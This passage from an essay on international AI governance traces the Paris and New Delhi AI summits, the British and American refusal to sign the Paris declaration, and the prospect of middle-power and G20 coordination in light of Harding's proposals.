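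The Paris summit's subjects and guests were closer to Harding's interests. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, a think tank, counted more than 300 corporate executives and 500 civil society representatives there. But attendance is a poor measure of influence. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, by two delegates from a research institute critical of the big technology companies, says that industry and governments were setting the terms in closed conversations outside the summit. Kak and Myers West blamed the "false urgency" of the arms race for pushing the public interest aside. Harding would probably recognise that complaint, and so might Bouverot and Tisné, whose essay in her anthology rejects the race framing and asks for AI policy that benefits the public. Yet France also used the summit to advertise its own huge investments, which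 suggests that a host can object to the race and still want to do well in it.

Paris was worse for the coalition, because the UK broke with the other five over the final statement. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* called the British and American refusals a blow to hopes for a concerted approach. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found "deep fractures" in international AI governance and said the summits might no longer play the role their founders intended at Bletchley.

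The New Delhi summit partly supported Harding's view about general principles, since the US, China and dozens of other countries endorsed the same declaration. She has praised the space treaty for being short and limited, so she might not mind that the declaration was modest. But the treaty contained a firm ban, and the declaration has no comparable ban. The summit's emphasis on practical uses of AI fits her wish for joint work on problems such as disease and food security, though it is unclear how much will follow.

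A lasting coalition doesn't seem to have emerged either, although India had promoted the summit as an opportunity for middle powers. Eight months later, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described these countries as increasingly aware that they needed to cooperate, and urged the UK to help. One reason may be that a coalition needs continuous work among a few governments, whereas each summit brings together a large crowd, including both superpowers and the companies, for a few days under a new host.

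The G20 might suit Harding's purposes better, since it is the kind of existing institution she prefers and all six of her countries are members. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) proposed in December that the UK use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warned that it would need the support of both the US and China, which are also members.
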